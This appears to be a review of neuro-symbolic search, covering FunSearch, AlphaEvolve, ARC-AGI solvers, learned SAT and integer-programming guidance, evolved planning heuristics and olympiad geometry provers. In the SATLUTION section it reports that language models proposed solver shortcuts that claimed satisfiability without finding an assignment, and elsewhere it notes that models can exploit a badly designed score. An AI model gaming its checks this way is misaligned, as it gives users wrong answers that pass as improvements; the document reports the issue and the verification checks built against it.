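FunSearch also improved the lower bound on how fast the largest cap set grows as the dimension increases. Mathematicians had proved that, in the long run, its size grows by a factor of at least 2.2180 and at most 2.756 per dimension. The lower bound had relied on SAT solvers, and FunSearch raised it to 2.2184. The researchers then read FunSearch's function and noticed that it treated the positions in each vector symmetrically. They used this symmetry to find better constructions, which they might not have found from a list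 of vectors alone.

These results beat the published records, so the language model could not simply have copied them from its training text. But people had supplied the evaluator and most of the program, and had chosen a problem whose score rises gradually. The choice of language model mattered less. Romera-Paredes and colleagues used a fast model instead of a better but slower one, and reported that the results were not very sensitive to this choice.

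### AlphaEvolve and matrix multiplication

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues introduced in *AlphaEvolve* (2025), extends this method from a single function to larger programs. It uses the same basic loop, in which a language model alters some of the better programs in a population and an evaluator scores the results (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025). AlphaEvolve can also keep programs of different lengths and complexity so that one early success does not displace other approaches (*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, 2026).

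AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices, which are grids of numbers. The usual method takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Treating a 4×4 matrix as four 2×2 blocks and applying Strassen's method at both levels takes 7 × 7, or 49. AlphaEvolve's method takes 48 and works for matrices of complex numbers, which include all ordinary numbers.

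AlphaEvolve improved a program that searches for multiplication methods by adjusting numerical values, and that program found the new method with 48 multiplications. Anyone can confirm the method by expanding its formulas.

The saving grows with the size of the matrices, because the method can also be applied to blocks within them. Multiplying two 1,024×1,024 matrices this way uses the method at five levels and takes 48^5, or about 255 million, multiplications, about 10% fewer than the 282 million Strassen's method needs. The gain may be smaller in practice, since these methods also need many additions. For very large matrices, theorists already had methods whose work grows more slowly.

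People still do much of the work, since they have to describe the problem and supply a starting program and an evaluator. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months discovering which constraints and scores would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. A language model can exploit a badly designed score. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that an open system matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems, so the method does not depend on one company's models.

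Researchers have applied similar loops to SAT solvers and planning heuristics. Some have also replaced the fixed loop with a coding agent, a language model that chooses which files to edit and which tests to run. Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *How Good Are Coding Agents at Automatic Algorithm Design?* that such agents generally matched or beat fixed loops on scheduling and routing problems, although one fixed loop did better on a scheduling task with the same model. The agents could improve expert-written programs. Starting from scratch, they beat the human-designed programs on the simpler scheduling problem but remained far behind on the travelling salesman problem and two industrial tasks. Their changes to one very complex routing program improved its results no more than adjusting a simple setting did.

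### The ARC-AGI puzzles

The cap-set and matrix results come from long searches on single problems. ARC-AGI, a series of tests that François Chollet began in 2019, instead measures how well a system can find many different rules from little evidence. A puzzle in the first two versions shows two to six pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns each "before" grid into its "after" grid, then apply it to a new grid. Case and Danger explain that every puzzle has its own rule, but all the rules use basic ideas such as movement and counting. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, usually combines two or more rules in a puzzle and leaves out puzzles that brute-force search had solved. People take a median of 2.3 minutes per attempt.

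A program that turns one grid into another can express such a rule, and a solver can test the program on the example pairs before using it. *Combining LLMs and Genetic Search for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) measured what search adds to a language model's guesses. The model wrote a few programs for each of 60 public puzzles, which solved two of them. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines the better programs, then solved four more by testing 8,000 candidates per generation without calling the model again.

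Other systems use the language model throughout. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) surveys several of them. Pang's system adds promising programs to a library, as DreamCoder does, and scored 26.0% on ARC-AGI-2. Berman's scored 29.4% by evolving instructions in plain English instead of code. The system can still test these instructions on the example pairs, but a language model has to carry them out, so they lack the exactness of a program.

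### AlexNot, a solver without a neural network

Case and Danger built AlexNot to see how far a purely symbolic program could get. It uses evolutionary search to look for the program that best compresses the example grids, meaning a short program that leaves few errors to correct. A program that listed every correct colour would leave no errors but would score badly for length. Hand-written pattern-matchers, based on the ideas the puzzles use, guide the search, as a neural network does in DeepCoder.

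AlexNot solved 16 of the 120 puzzles (13.33%) in ARC-AGI-2's public evaluation set. It used 30 processor-seconds per puzzle, at a cost of $0.000035. Case and Danger combined it with NVARC, a neural system that had won the 2025 contest, and the combined system scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard.

Other systems had scored much higher by the end of 2026. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reports that the company Poetiq reached 75% with GPT-5.2. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to results from ARC Prize, the contest's organiser, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). Entries in the 2026 contest had to run offline on limited hardware. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, won with a score of 91.25%.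 *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry in which copies of an open language model write and test programs for each puzzle, and another stage revises their answers.

| System | Score | Puzzles used | Computing budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNot | 13.33% | Public | $0.000035 per puzzle |
| NVARC, 2025 winner | 24.03% | Private | Contest limits |
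| AlexNot with NVARC | 31.53% | Semi-private | Contest limits |
| Poetiq with GPT-5.2 | 75% | Public | Just under $8 per puzzle |
| Frieder's entry | 87.22% | Semi-private | Four graphics processors for 12 hours |
| Fields Model, 2026 winner | 91.25% | Private | Contest limits |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | Semi-private | Outside the contest limits |

### What the test sets and budgets allow one to conclude

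The *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026) describes public, semi-private and private evaluation sets of 120 puzzles each. Anyone can read the public puzzles, so developers may fit their programs to them, even unintentionally. The organisers keep the semi-private puzzles secret but use them to test commercial models, so the models' providers could in principle have seen them. Only the private puzzles have never left the organisers' control.

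These differences matter when scores are close. Case and Danger describe AlexNot's result as on par with the top three private scores of 2025, the lowest of which was 12.64%. But AlexNot's score of 16 out of 120 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8% to 21%, and the 2025 scores come from a different set. AlexNot and NVARC together scored 7.5 points more than NVARC alone, but also on different puzzles, so the gain from combining them is hard to measure exactly. If the sets are equally difficult, the two systems mostly solve different puzzles, since their separate scores add up to only 37%.

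The strongest learned systems are much better at these puzzles than AlexNot is. Differences between the sets could not plausibly explain the gap between 13% and 96%. Leaked puzzles are also unlikely to explain high scores in general, because Fields Model reached 91.25% offline on the private set.

The budgets support a narrower claim in AlexNot's favour, that symbolic search can solve some puzzles designed to resist brute force at almost no cost. Poetiq spent up to about 230,000 times as much per puzzle. Even the contest machines allow much more computing time than AlexNot needs. Frieder's four graphics processors provide 48 processor-hours for 240 hidden puzzles, or 12 minutes each, while AlexNot uses half a minute on an ordinary processor.

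AlexNot might solve more with a larger budget, but 230,000 times as much computing would let a blind search with 35 choices per step find programs only three or four steps longer. AlexNot's pattern-matchers would add more steps than that, though probably not enough to reach 96% without better guidance. There are also cheap neural systems. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* reports 7% on ARC-AGI-2 with a small network trained from scratch, and Faisal mentions a system with 76 million weights that scored 35.69% on the 2026 leaderboard.

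### Writing down the rules of a game

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the grid pairs with small games that come without instructions. The score compares the number of actions a system takes with the number people take on their first try. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan their moves. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% without this method and 95.35% with it.

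The model's weights didn't change, so the improvement came from the surrounding software. But that software also gave the model a second attempt, with more reasoning, at any game on which it scored below 80, and kept the better result. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the benefit of writing programs. Stronger models also need less help of this kind. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in ARC Prize's standard set-up, and 100% with software that let it carry its reasoning over from one move to the next.

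## Solvers and planners improved by learned models, 2018–2026

Learned models can also improve hand-built, general-purpose solvers and planners. A neural network inside the solver can guide the search as it runs. Alternatively, a language model can rewrite the solver's code in advance, and the new solver then runs without a network.

### NeuroSAT

In *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision*, Selsam, Lamm and colleagues (2018) tested whether a neural network could solve SAT problems without a symbolic solver. Their network, NeuroSAT, keeps a list of 128 numbers for each clause and each literal of a formula. In every round, it updates each clause's list using the lists of the literals in that clause. It then updates each literal's list using the lists of its negation and of the clauses that contain it. All clauses share one update rule and all literals share another, so the network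 accepts formulas of any size.

The training formulas were random, had 10 to 40 variables, and came in pairs that differed only in the sign of one literal. Only one formula in each pair had a solution, and during training the network was told only whether each formula had one. It correctly predicted whether a solution existed for 85% of new formulas with 40 variables. When it predicted a solution, a solution could usually be read from the lists of numbers it kept for the literals. These lists fell into two clusters, and setting the literals in one cluster to true and those in the other to false gave a valid assignment for 70% of the formulas that had one.

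The network could solve larger formulas when it ran for longer. It solved under 10% of satisfiable 200-variable formulas in the 26 rounds used in training, and 25% in four times as many rounds. But it could not prove that a formula has no solution, and searched for one indefinitely. It was also far less reliable than ordinary solvers. MiniSat, a standard CDCL solver, needed fewer than ten backjumps on average for the 40-variable formulas. Selsam and colleagues saw "no obvious path" to beating such solvers.

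### The cost of calling a network

A network might be more useful for choosing which variable a CDCL solver should decide next, but each call to the network is slow. Selsam and Bjørner (2019), in *Guiding High-Performance SAT Solvers with Unsat-Core Predictions*, note that a solver makes tens of thousands of assignments per second, while one call to a network like NeuroSAT can take hundreds of milliseconds or more on an industrial formula, even with a graphics processor. If a solver makes 10,000 decisions per second and a call takes half a second, calling the network before every decision would make the solver about 5,000 times slower. The network's advice would have to eliminate more than 99.98% of the decisions for the solver to finish as quickly as it would without the network.

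Selsam and Bjørner therefore called their network, NeuroCore, only occasionally. It predicts which variables appear in the formula's unsatisfiable core, a subset of the clauses that cannot all be satisfied together. CDCL solvers keep an activity score for each variable, based on recent conflicts, and assign a value to the most active one first. Every 100 seconds, the modified MiniSat replaced all these scores with NeuroCore's predictions and continued as usual. New conflicts outweigh the predictions within a fraction of a second, but by then the solver may have moved to a more useful part of the search space.

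On 400 problems from the 2018 SAT Competition, NeuroCore raised the number that MiniSat solved from 187 to 205. Selsam and Bjørner also tested it with Glucose, another CDCL solver, and then replaced the network's predictions with random numbers:

| Version of Glucose | Competition problems solved | 303 scheduling problems |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 186 | baseline |
| With NeuroCore's scores | 206 | 20% more solved |
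| With random scores | 206 | 2.5% fewer solved |

On the competition problems, the improvement came from occasionally disrupting the solver's priorities, and the network's predictions added little or nothing. The predictions did help on the scheduling problems; NeuroCore had trained on smaller parts of those, whereas the competition problems came from many unfamiliar fields.

An earlier version of Selsam and Bjørner's paper reported that random scores badly harmed the solver. They later found that a programming error had randomised the scores at every decision instead of occasionally. The corrected experiment showed that not all of the gain came from the network.

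### Learned branching in integer programming

The time spent calling a network matters less when each decision already takes a long time, as in integer programming. The goal in integer programming is to find whole numbers that give the best total within certain limits. Suppose a factory earns 5 per chair and 4 per table, and its limits are 6 × chairs + 4 × tables ≤ 24 and chairs + 2 × tables ≤ 6. If fractions were allowed, the best plan would be 3 chairs and 1.5 tables, which earns 21.

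Since half a table is useless, the solver uses a method called branch-and-bound. It splits the problem into one branch with at most 1 table and another with at least 2. The best fractional plans in these branches earn 20.67 and 18. The solver then splits the first branch by the number of chairs and finds a plan with 4 chairs and no tables, which earns 20. It can now discard the branch with at least 2 tables, because nothing in it earns more than 18.

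A solver may have thousands of variables to split on in a large problem, and a good choice leaves far fewer branches to examine. Strong branching, an effective but slow rule, tests several variables by partly solving the branches each would create before choosing one. *Exact Combinatorial Optimization with Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) describes a network that learned to imitate strong branching with less computation. Its input is a graph that links each variable to the constraints in which it appears. On large problems, the network outperformed the hand-designed branching rules of a leading solver.

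A bad choice by the network can slow the solver down but can't make it return a wrong answer. Whichever variable the network picks, the two branches together contain every whole-number solution, and the solver discards a branch only when the calculated bound rules out a better solution there.

### Random values instead of a network

*What's Wrong with Deep Learning in Tree Search for Combinatorial Optimization* (2022) found another case in which the network contributed nothing. It re-examined a hybrid program by Li and colleagues for finding large independent sets. An independent set is a group of points in a graph with no link between any two of them. A network scores the points, and a tree search uses the scores to decide which to add. The program can also use reductions, which simplify the graph before the search, and local search, which improves a set through small changes.

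The study replaced the network's scores with random values. With random values alone, the search found no solution for 80% of the larger random graphs of most types. With reductions and local search switched on, the results were very similar whether the search used the network or random values. On one standard collection of problems, the random version was often faster because it didn't run a network. The study concluded that reductions and local search accounted for most of the solution quality, and called the tree search a "smarter brute-force" approach.

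These results contradicted the original paper by Li and colleagues. Learned guidance does help some searches. In the Sokoban experiments, Levin tree search solved far fewer levels without its network, but it had no other strong component to make up for the loss. When a hybrid contains a good symbolic method, researchers need to compare its network with random guidance before crediting the network for the hybrid's performance.

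### Language models rewrite SAT solvers

A language model that rewrites a solver's code finishes before the solver runs, so the model's speed doesn't affect solving time. In *SolSearch*, Sheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) had a model rewrite selected functions of existing solvers and kept the versions that performed best. In their example, the model rewrites the function that updates the activity scores, the same scores that NeuroCore replaced. With the rewritten code, the solver Z3 finished 21 of 40 problems about moving a knight around a chessboard within 500 seconds, up from 17 before.

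In September 2025, Yu and colleagues introduced SATLUTION, which extends the AlphaEvolve approach from a single file to a whole solver with hundreds of files. They gave it the code of five solvers from the 2024 SAT Competition. In each cycle, one language model plans a change based on the code and the results from earlier cycles, and a second model edits the code. The new solver then runs on 400 problems from the 2024 competition, which takes about an hour on 800 machines. SATLUTION ran for 70 cycles.

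The danger is that a model may write a solver that is fast because it is wrong. In early trials without the researchers' written rules, the models proposed shortcuts that guessed that a formula was satisfiable without finding an assignment. Of 20 cycles, 7 failed and another 8 produced much worse solvers. Yu and colleagues therefore added rules that forbid such shortcuts, along with two stages of checks that every new version must pass before its speed counts:

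- It has to compile and solve 115 easy formulas without crashing or giving a wrong answer.
- On a larger set of problems with known answers, a program checks every assignment against its formula, and a separate proof checker verifies every claim that a formula has no solution.

Even with the rules, 11 versions crashed on some problems, 4 failed the checks on their answers or proofs, and 9 were much slower. SATLUTION detected these failures automatically and dropped those versions.

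Yu and colleagues tested the final solvers on the 2025 competition's problems, which had not been used in the 70 cycles. The best three solved 347, 345 and 344 problems, compared with 334 for the competition's winner and 331 for the runner-up. These tests were all run on the researchers' own computers, which were faster than the competition's. The winner's official score was 327. The paper describes the winner as human-designed but in one passage calls it "the evolved solver", so humans may not have designed it entirely.

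It is also unclear which changes produced the gain. The models added ways to switch between strategies based on recent results, a method for exploiting symmetries, and more compact storage of clauses. Together they added more than 10,000 lines of code, and Yu and colleagues considered the changes too entangled to test separately. People had also written the initial rules and the program that measured performance.

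### Why the guarantees survive

Users can trust the solver's answers without understanding those 10,000 lines because they can check each answer. They can substitute an assignment into the formula, or use a proof checker to confirm a proof that no solution exists. The guarantee depends on a small checker that the language model did not write. It doesn't cover speed, and a rewritten solver may still crash or run out of time on formulas outside the test set.

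With planning heuristics, the model changes much less of the program, writing only the function that estimates the distance to the goal. The unchanged search code applies only legal steps and returns a plan only when it reaches the goal, so every plan it returns is valid, however poor the estimates are.

A bad heuristic doesn't normally prevent a planner from finding a plan. Greedy best-first search keeps the less promising states in a queue. Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp (2026) point out in *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning* that it will find a plan if one exists, whatever the heuristic, as long as it eventually expands every state it generates. The exception is a heuristic that wrongly labels a state as a dead end, because the planner may then discard the only route to the goal. Finding a shortest plan depends more on the heuristic, since A* guarantees one only if the heuristic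 never overestimates the remaining distance to the goal.

### Evolving a heuristic for any planning task

In May 2026, Gestrin and Seipp used language models to write heuristics that, like the FF heuristic, work on any planning task. A good heuristic must be fast to compute and informed enough that the planner examines few states. Suppose a planner solves a task in 10 seconds with one heuristic, making 10,000 estimates at 1,000 per second. With a better-informed heuristic, it needs half as many estimates, but each takes three times as long, so the planner takes 15 seconds.

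Gestrin and Seipp sorted the heuristics into a 4×4 grid by how informed and how fast they were, and kept only the best one in each cell to preserve different trade-offs between the two. In each round, a language model was given a heuristic from the grid, along with some of the best so far, and wrote a new version in C++. If the code failed to compile or run, a model was given the error message and had up to four attempts to repair it. The planner then tested the heuristic on 100 training tasks from ten domains, or types of task. A run took 320 rounds and cost about $16 to $33 in language-model fees.

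Nine runs started from FF and nine from the blind heuristic, which can tell only whether a state is a goal. These are the results for greedy search on 720 tasks from eight domains that played no part in the training:

| Heuristic | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Blind | 116 |
| FF | 350 |
| Best of 19 existing heuristics | 352 |
| Best evolved from FF | 352 |
| Best evolved from blind | 368 |

The lead of 16 tasks is modest, and both the evolved and the existing heuristics in the table are the ones that did best on these same test tasks. Still, the best evolved heuristic matched or beat heuristics that specialists had developed over decades.

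The trivial blind heuristic was also the better starting point in training, where three of its nine runs scored higher than every run from FF. FF could already solve all the training tasks, so the easiest way to improve its score was to make it faster. The best heuristic evolved from FF gives the same estimates as FF, only faster. Runs from the blind heuristic produced more varied programs, but some were weaker.

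But the winning program was a version of FF. The models were not given FF's code during the run, and Gestrin and Seipp concluded that they had memorised the method in training. The new version adds a penalty to FF's estimate whenever several steps of FF's simplified plan change the same part of the state. In Gripper, where FF ignores that an arm holding a ball is full, this raises the estimate if one arm has to pick up several balls. The penalty is a crude correction for the effects that FF ignores, and it takes little time to compute.

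### Counterexamples and proofs

Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp gave a language model counterexamples to its heuristics instead of scores, which do not show where a heuristic went wrong. They wanted heuristics so accurate that a planner could always move to a neighbouring state with a lower estimate and never get stuck. A program looked for a state where this failed and showed it to the model, together with the estimates for the neighbouring states. The model needed an average of 3.4 attempts per domain, whereas an earlier method always generated 25 heuristics. Evaluating the candidates took about 11 minutes per domain instead of 206 processor-hours.

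Finding no counterexample in the training tasks doesn't prove that none exists in larger ones. LeanPlan, which Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues (2026) introduced in October, requires a proof that the heuristic never overestimates. A coding agent based on GPT-5.6 Sol writes a heuristic for one domain and its proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The planner runs the same code that the proof is about, so there is no separate working version in which errors could be introduced.

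Comparing the heuristic with the true distance in every possible state would be as hard as solving all the tasks. The proof therefore establishes two simpler facts:

- The estimate is 0 at every goal.
- No single step lowers the estimate by more than the step's cost.

If a plan has eight steps that cost 1 each, the estimate can fall by at most 8 along the way. Since it ends at 0, it must have started at 8 or less. The same reasoning applies to every plan, including the shortest.

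One of the domains is Miconic, in which a lift takes passengers to their floors. Boarding a passenger, letting one out and moving the lift to any other floor each count as one step. LeanPlan's heuristic is

2W + R + F,

where W is the number of passengers still waiting, R is the number in the lift, and F is the number of different floors the lift still has to visit, not counting the current one. Suppose the lift is at floor 1 with one passenger inside, who is going to floor 4. Two others are waiting, one at floor 1 and one at floor 2, and both want floor 3. The estimate is 2×2 + 1 + 3 = 8, which is the length of the shortest plan.

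Each step lowers this estimate by at most 1. Boarding moves one passenger from W to R, which changes 2W + R by −2 + 1 = −1. Letting a passenger out lowers R by 1, and a move reaches at most one required floor. So the estimate is never too high, but it can be too low, for example if the lift has to visit a floor twice.

A heuristic that always returns 0 would pass the proof check, although it gives no guidance. LeanPlan therefore accepts a heuristic only if, using it, the planner solves at least as many training tasks as Scorpion, a leading symbolic planner, and expands fewer states on the tasks both solve. A separate program rechecks the proof and rejects it if it skips a step or adds an assumption to Lean's logic.

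Pereira and colleagues tested LeanPlan on ten domains from a 2023 planning competition and three new ones that the model could not have seen in public training data. Both planners used A* with a limit of 300 seconds per task:

| Test tasks | Scorpion | LeanPlan |
|---|---|---|
| Ten competition domains (900 tasks) | 221 | 281 |
| Three new domains (270 tasks) | 51 | 67 |
| Total (1,170 tasks) | 272 | 348 |

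More than half of LeanPlan's lead over Scorpion came from one domain, Spanner, where LeanPlan solved 72 tasks and Scorpion solved 30. In Spanner, a worker walks down a one-way path collecting spanners, each of which can tighten only one nut. LeanPlan's heuristic detects when too few spanners remain within reach, so the planner doesn't waste time on states that can't lead to a solution. Scorpion was ahead in five of the 13 domains.

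The comparison also gave LeanPlan an advantage, since Scorpion's method works on any domain without preparation, while the agent spent an average of 70 minutes and $17.30 designing each of LeanPlan's heuristics. Once a heuristic is designed, the planner can reuse it and its proof on new tasks without calling the model again. When both planners used a blind heuristic, LeanPlan solved 162 tasks and Scorpion 166, so the generated heuristics account for LeanPlan's lead.

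The guarantee applies only to tasks that satisfy any assumptions made in the proof, such as that no two blocks sit directly on the same block. LeanPlan rejects tasks that don't, as it did with three of the 1,170 test tasks. The proofs do not cover claims that a task is unsolvable, and users still have to trust Lean itself and the part of LeanPlan that reads the task description. Within those limits, the proof covers tasks of any size, unlike the sample-based guarantee of Sahay's 8-puzzle heuristic.

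### Improving a solver and starting from nothing

SATLUTION started from five mature solvers. In November 2026, Lv and colleagues compared how well coding agents improve an expert's program with how well they write one from scratch. For the second task, the agents received a description of the problem, examples and a program for checking solutions, but no existing solver. This table gives the best result in each category on new test problems. Lower is better, and a negative gap means beating the reference result:

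| Problem and measure | Human-designed program | Improved by an agent | Written from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow-shop scheduling, gap to best known result | 2.05% | 0.45% | −0.46% |
| Travelling salesman, gap to best known result | 2.24% | 0.0144% | 0.40% |
| Glass cutting, share of glass wasted | 5.3% | 5.2% | 18.7% |
| Power-grid maintenance, risk score | 17,166 | 16,959 | 16,696 |
| Truck loading, gap to best contest result | 0.42% | −0.29% | 21.7% |

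The last two rows cover only the test problems that every compared program solved reliably, which for grid maintenance means just six of 15.

Agents improved the human-designed program on all five problems. On the travelling salesman problem, however, the original program did just as well as the agents' version when it kept 100 routes instead of 300, with a gap of 0.0143%. On flow-shop scheduling, the agents changed the search itself, and the programs they wrote from scratch did even better. The human-designed programs in that comparison were fairly basic, so the result doesn't show that the agents beat the best available scheduler.

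The programs written from scratch for glass cutting and truck loading followed the rules. In truck loading, they produced a valid plan in all 315 test runs, while the human-designed program did so in 271. But the plans were expensive, so meeting complicated constraints proved much easier than finding a good solution that met them.

Gestrin and Seipp's success with a trivial starting heuristic doesn't contradict this, because their models had to write only one function for a planner that already contained years of expert work.

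## Geometry proofs with and without a neural network, 2024–2025

Thirty geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students, allow an unusually direct test of what a neural network adds to a symbolic program, because researchers have tried them with a network, without one, and with random guesses in its place. In *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024) took the problems from contests since 2000 to test AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind program that pairs a language model with a symbolic deduction engine.

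### The deduction engine

The engine starts from the facts in the problem, such as which points lie on one line and which lengths are equal, and applies rules to derive new facts. For example, if A, B, P and Q lie on a circle, with P and Q on the same side of AB, then the angles APB and AQB are equal. The engine stops when nothing new follows, usually after a few seconds or minutes. It always stops because a fixed set of points, unlike the Logic Theorist's axioms, leads to only finitely many facts of the kinds the engine records.

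Many proofs also need calculations with angles and lengths. The engine treats an angle as the difference between the directions of two lines, and uses logarithms to turn a ratio of lengths into a difference. The known facts then become linear equations, which the engine combines to derive new ones. Suppose four lengths satisfy a/b = b/c and a/d = d/c. Then log a + log c equals both 2 log b and 2 log d, so b = d.

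The geometric rules alone solve 7 of the 30 problems, and adding the algebra raises this to 14. *Euclid-Omni* (Li, Bi and colleagues, 2026) presents another engine of this type, which solved 16 problems with both parts and none with either alone.

### Why a proof may need a new point

The rules derive facts only about points already in the diagram. As *The Topological Dual of a Dataset* (2026) explains, none of them can conclude that another point exists. But many proofs need such a point. In an example by Trinh and colleagues, triangle ABC has AB = AC, and the goal is to prove that its angles at B and C are equal. The engine finds no proof, so the language model adds D, the midpoint of BC. Triangles ABD and ACD now have three pairs of equal sides, since AB = AC, BD = CD, and they share AD. Their corresponding angles are therefore equal, including those at B and C.

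It is difficult to choose which point to add. A diagram of ten points, no three on a line, has 45 midpoints, 90 reflections of one point through another, 360 feet of perpendiculars from a point to a line through two others, and 630 intersections of lines that don't share a point. That makes 1,125 choices for a single point and about 1.4 billion sequences of three, even without counting circles or the further choices that each new point creates.

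### How AlphaGeometry learned to add points

Few human geometry proofs exist in a form usable for training, so Trinh and colleagues generated their own. A program created nearly a billion random sets of starting facts, and the engine deduced everything it could from each. For each deduced fact, the program traced which points the proof used. If the proof used a point that was not needed to state the problem, the program moved that point from the problem to the answer. For instance, a random diagram that included the midpoint D could produce the problem about the triangle with two equal sides, with D as the point to add.

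This gave 100 million different theorems with proofs, and about 9 million of the proofs used an added point. None of the 30 test problems appeared among the theorems.

AlphaGeometry first runs the engine alone. If that fails, the language model generates up to 32 constructions, and the engine runs again with each. The search then continues from up to 512 of the most probable sets of added points, for at most 16 rounds.

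### Results on the 30 problems

Two teams later tried the same problems without a language model. Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) used an older algebraic method in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*. Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025) introduced HAGeo, which chooses auxiliary points by numerical rules, in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*.

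| Method | Neural network? | Solved, out of 30 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry's engine alone | No | 14 | Trinh and colleagues |
| Engine with points from GPT-4 | Yes | 15 | Trinh and colleagues |
| Engine with hand-written construction rules | No | 18 | Trinh and colleagues |
| AlphaGeometry | Yes | 25 (one proof wrong) | Trinh and colleagues; correction by Duan and colleagues |
| Wu's method | No | 15 | Sinha and colleagues |
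| Wu's method and AlphaGeometry's engine | No | 21 | Sinha and colleagues |
| HAGeo's engine alone | No | 15 | Duan and colleagues |
| HAGeo's engine with random points | No | 25 | Duan and colleagues |
| HAGeo | No | 28 | Duan and colleagues |

By a rough conversion of contest scores, an average silver medallist would solve 22.9 of these problems and an average gold medallist 25.9.

The wrong proof is for Problem 1 of the 2020 contest. One step assumes that three points lie on a line without proving it. The engine is supposed to allow only valid steps, but that is guaranteed only if its code is correct. An IMO gold medallist checked HAGeo's proofs by hand.

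### Wu's method

Wen-Tsun Wu's method, from the 1970s, replaces geometric reasoning with algebra. For example, it can prove that an angle in a semicircle is a right angle. If the ends of the diameter are at (−1, 0) and (1, 0) and the third point is at (x, y), then the third point is on the circle if x² + y² − 1 = 0. The lines from it to the two ends are perpendicular if (x + 1)(x − 1) + y² = 0. This expands to the same equation, so the theorem holds.

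For harder problems, which have many unknowns and equations, Wu's method divides the conclusion's polynomial by those of the given facts, one after another. A final remainder of zero proves the theorem, except in special cases such as a triangle that collapses into a line. The method needs no added points and can in principle settle all 30 problems, but the polynomials may grow until the computer runs out of memory. The resulting proof also gives a reader little insight.

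Trinh and colleagues had reported that Wu's method solved ten of the 30 problems. Sinha and colleagues translated the problems by hand for existing software and solved 15 on a laptop, 14 of them within five seconds. Four of the 30 could not be expressed in that software. AlphaGeometry had failed to solve two of the 15 solved problems, so the two programs together solve 27.

### HAGeo looks for coincidences

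HAGeo relies on the idea that a useful point often lies on more lines or circles than one would expect. Two lines usually meet somewhere, but a third rarely passes through the same point by chance. HAGeo gives every point in the diagram coordinates, which the engine already needs for simple checks, and looks for six kinds of construction:

- a point where three or more lines meet;
- a point where at least three lines and circles meet, including at least one circle;
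- the midpoint of two points, if it lies on another line or a circle;
- the reflection of one point through another, if it lies on another line or a circle;
- the foot of a perpendicular from a point to a line, if it also lies on a second line;
- a random construction, in case the other rules miss something useful.

If three lines seem to meet at one point, HAGeo adds a new point defined as the intersection of two of them. The engine still has to prove that the third line passes through it.

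In each attempt, HAGeo makes six random choices from these candidates and gives the engine 60 seconds. It made up to 4,096 attempts per problem on a 64-core machine without graphics processors. Its proof of Problem 6 from 2008, one of the hardest in the set, needs only two added points, both feet of perpendiculars.

The engine is also more than 20 times as fast as AlphaGeometry's. An average run on the 30 problems takes 1.75 seconds instead of 42.77. Speed matters more as a program adds points. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) reports that the time for one of the original engine's slowest steps can grow with the eighth power of the number of points. Going from 10 points to 16 could make that step take about 43 times as long.

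### Harder problems

Duan and colleagues also assembled HAGeo-409, a set of 409 olympiad problems that users of a mathematics platform had rated for difficulty from 1 to 7. Their average difficulty is 3.47, compared with 2.85 for the original 30 problems.

| Difficulty | Problems | AlphaGeometry | Random points, 2,048 attempts | HAGeo, 2,048 attempts | HAGeo, 8,192 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
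| 1 to 3 | 161 | 118 | 127 | 141 | 149 |
| 3 to 4 | 112 | 44 | 62 | 87 | 93 |
| 4 to 5 | 71 | 13 | 13 | 29 | 36 |
| 5 to 6 | 43 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| 6 to 7 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 409 | 177 | 204 | 263 | 287 |

AlphaGeometry kept only 16 sets of points at a time instead of 512 to fit the same machine and time limit, which probably lowered its score. In the original tests, keeping only eight reduced its score on the 30 problems from 25 to 21. HAGeo's advantage over random points is clearest on problems of medium difficulty. Above level 5, even 8,192 attempts solved only 9 of 65 problems.

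### AlphaGeometry2

Google DeepMind improved both halves of its own system. On a fuller set of 50 IMO problems from 2000 to 2024, AlphaGeometry solved 27 and AlphaGeometry2 solved 42, while an average gold medallist would solve 40.9. AlphaGeometry2 also solved all of the original 30 problems. Chervonyi and colleagues describe five main changes.

The new system's formal language can express 88% of the problems, up from 66%, because it covers moving points and more kinds of equation. The engine is over 300 times faster. The language models are larger and were trained on about 300 million theorems, half of which use added points. Several searches run in parallel and share the facts they prove.

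The remaining change lets the engine handle two points that may turn out to be the same. Suppose the goal is to prove that the intersection X of lines a and b lies on a circle. The language model can add a new point X′ where line a meets the circle. If the engine proves that X′ also lies on line b, then X and X′ are the same point, so X is on the circle. HAGeo's engine can also handle identical points.

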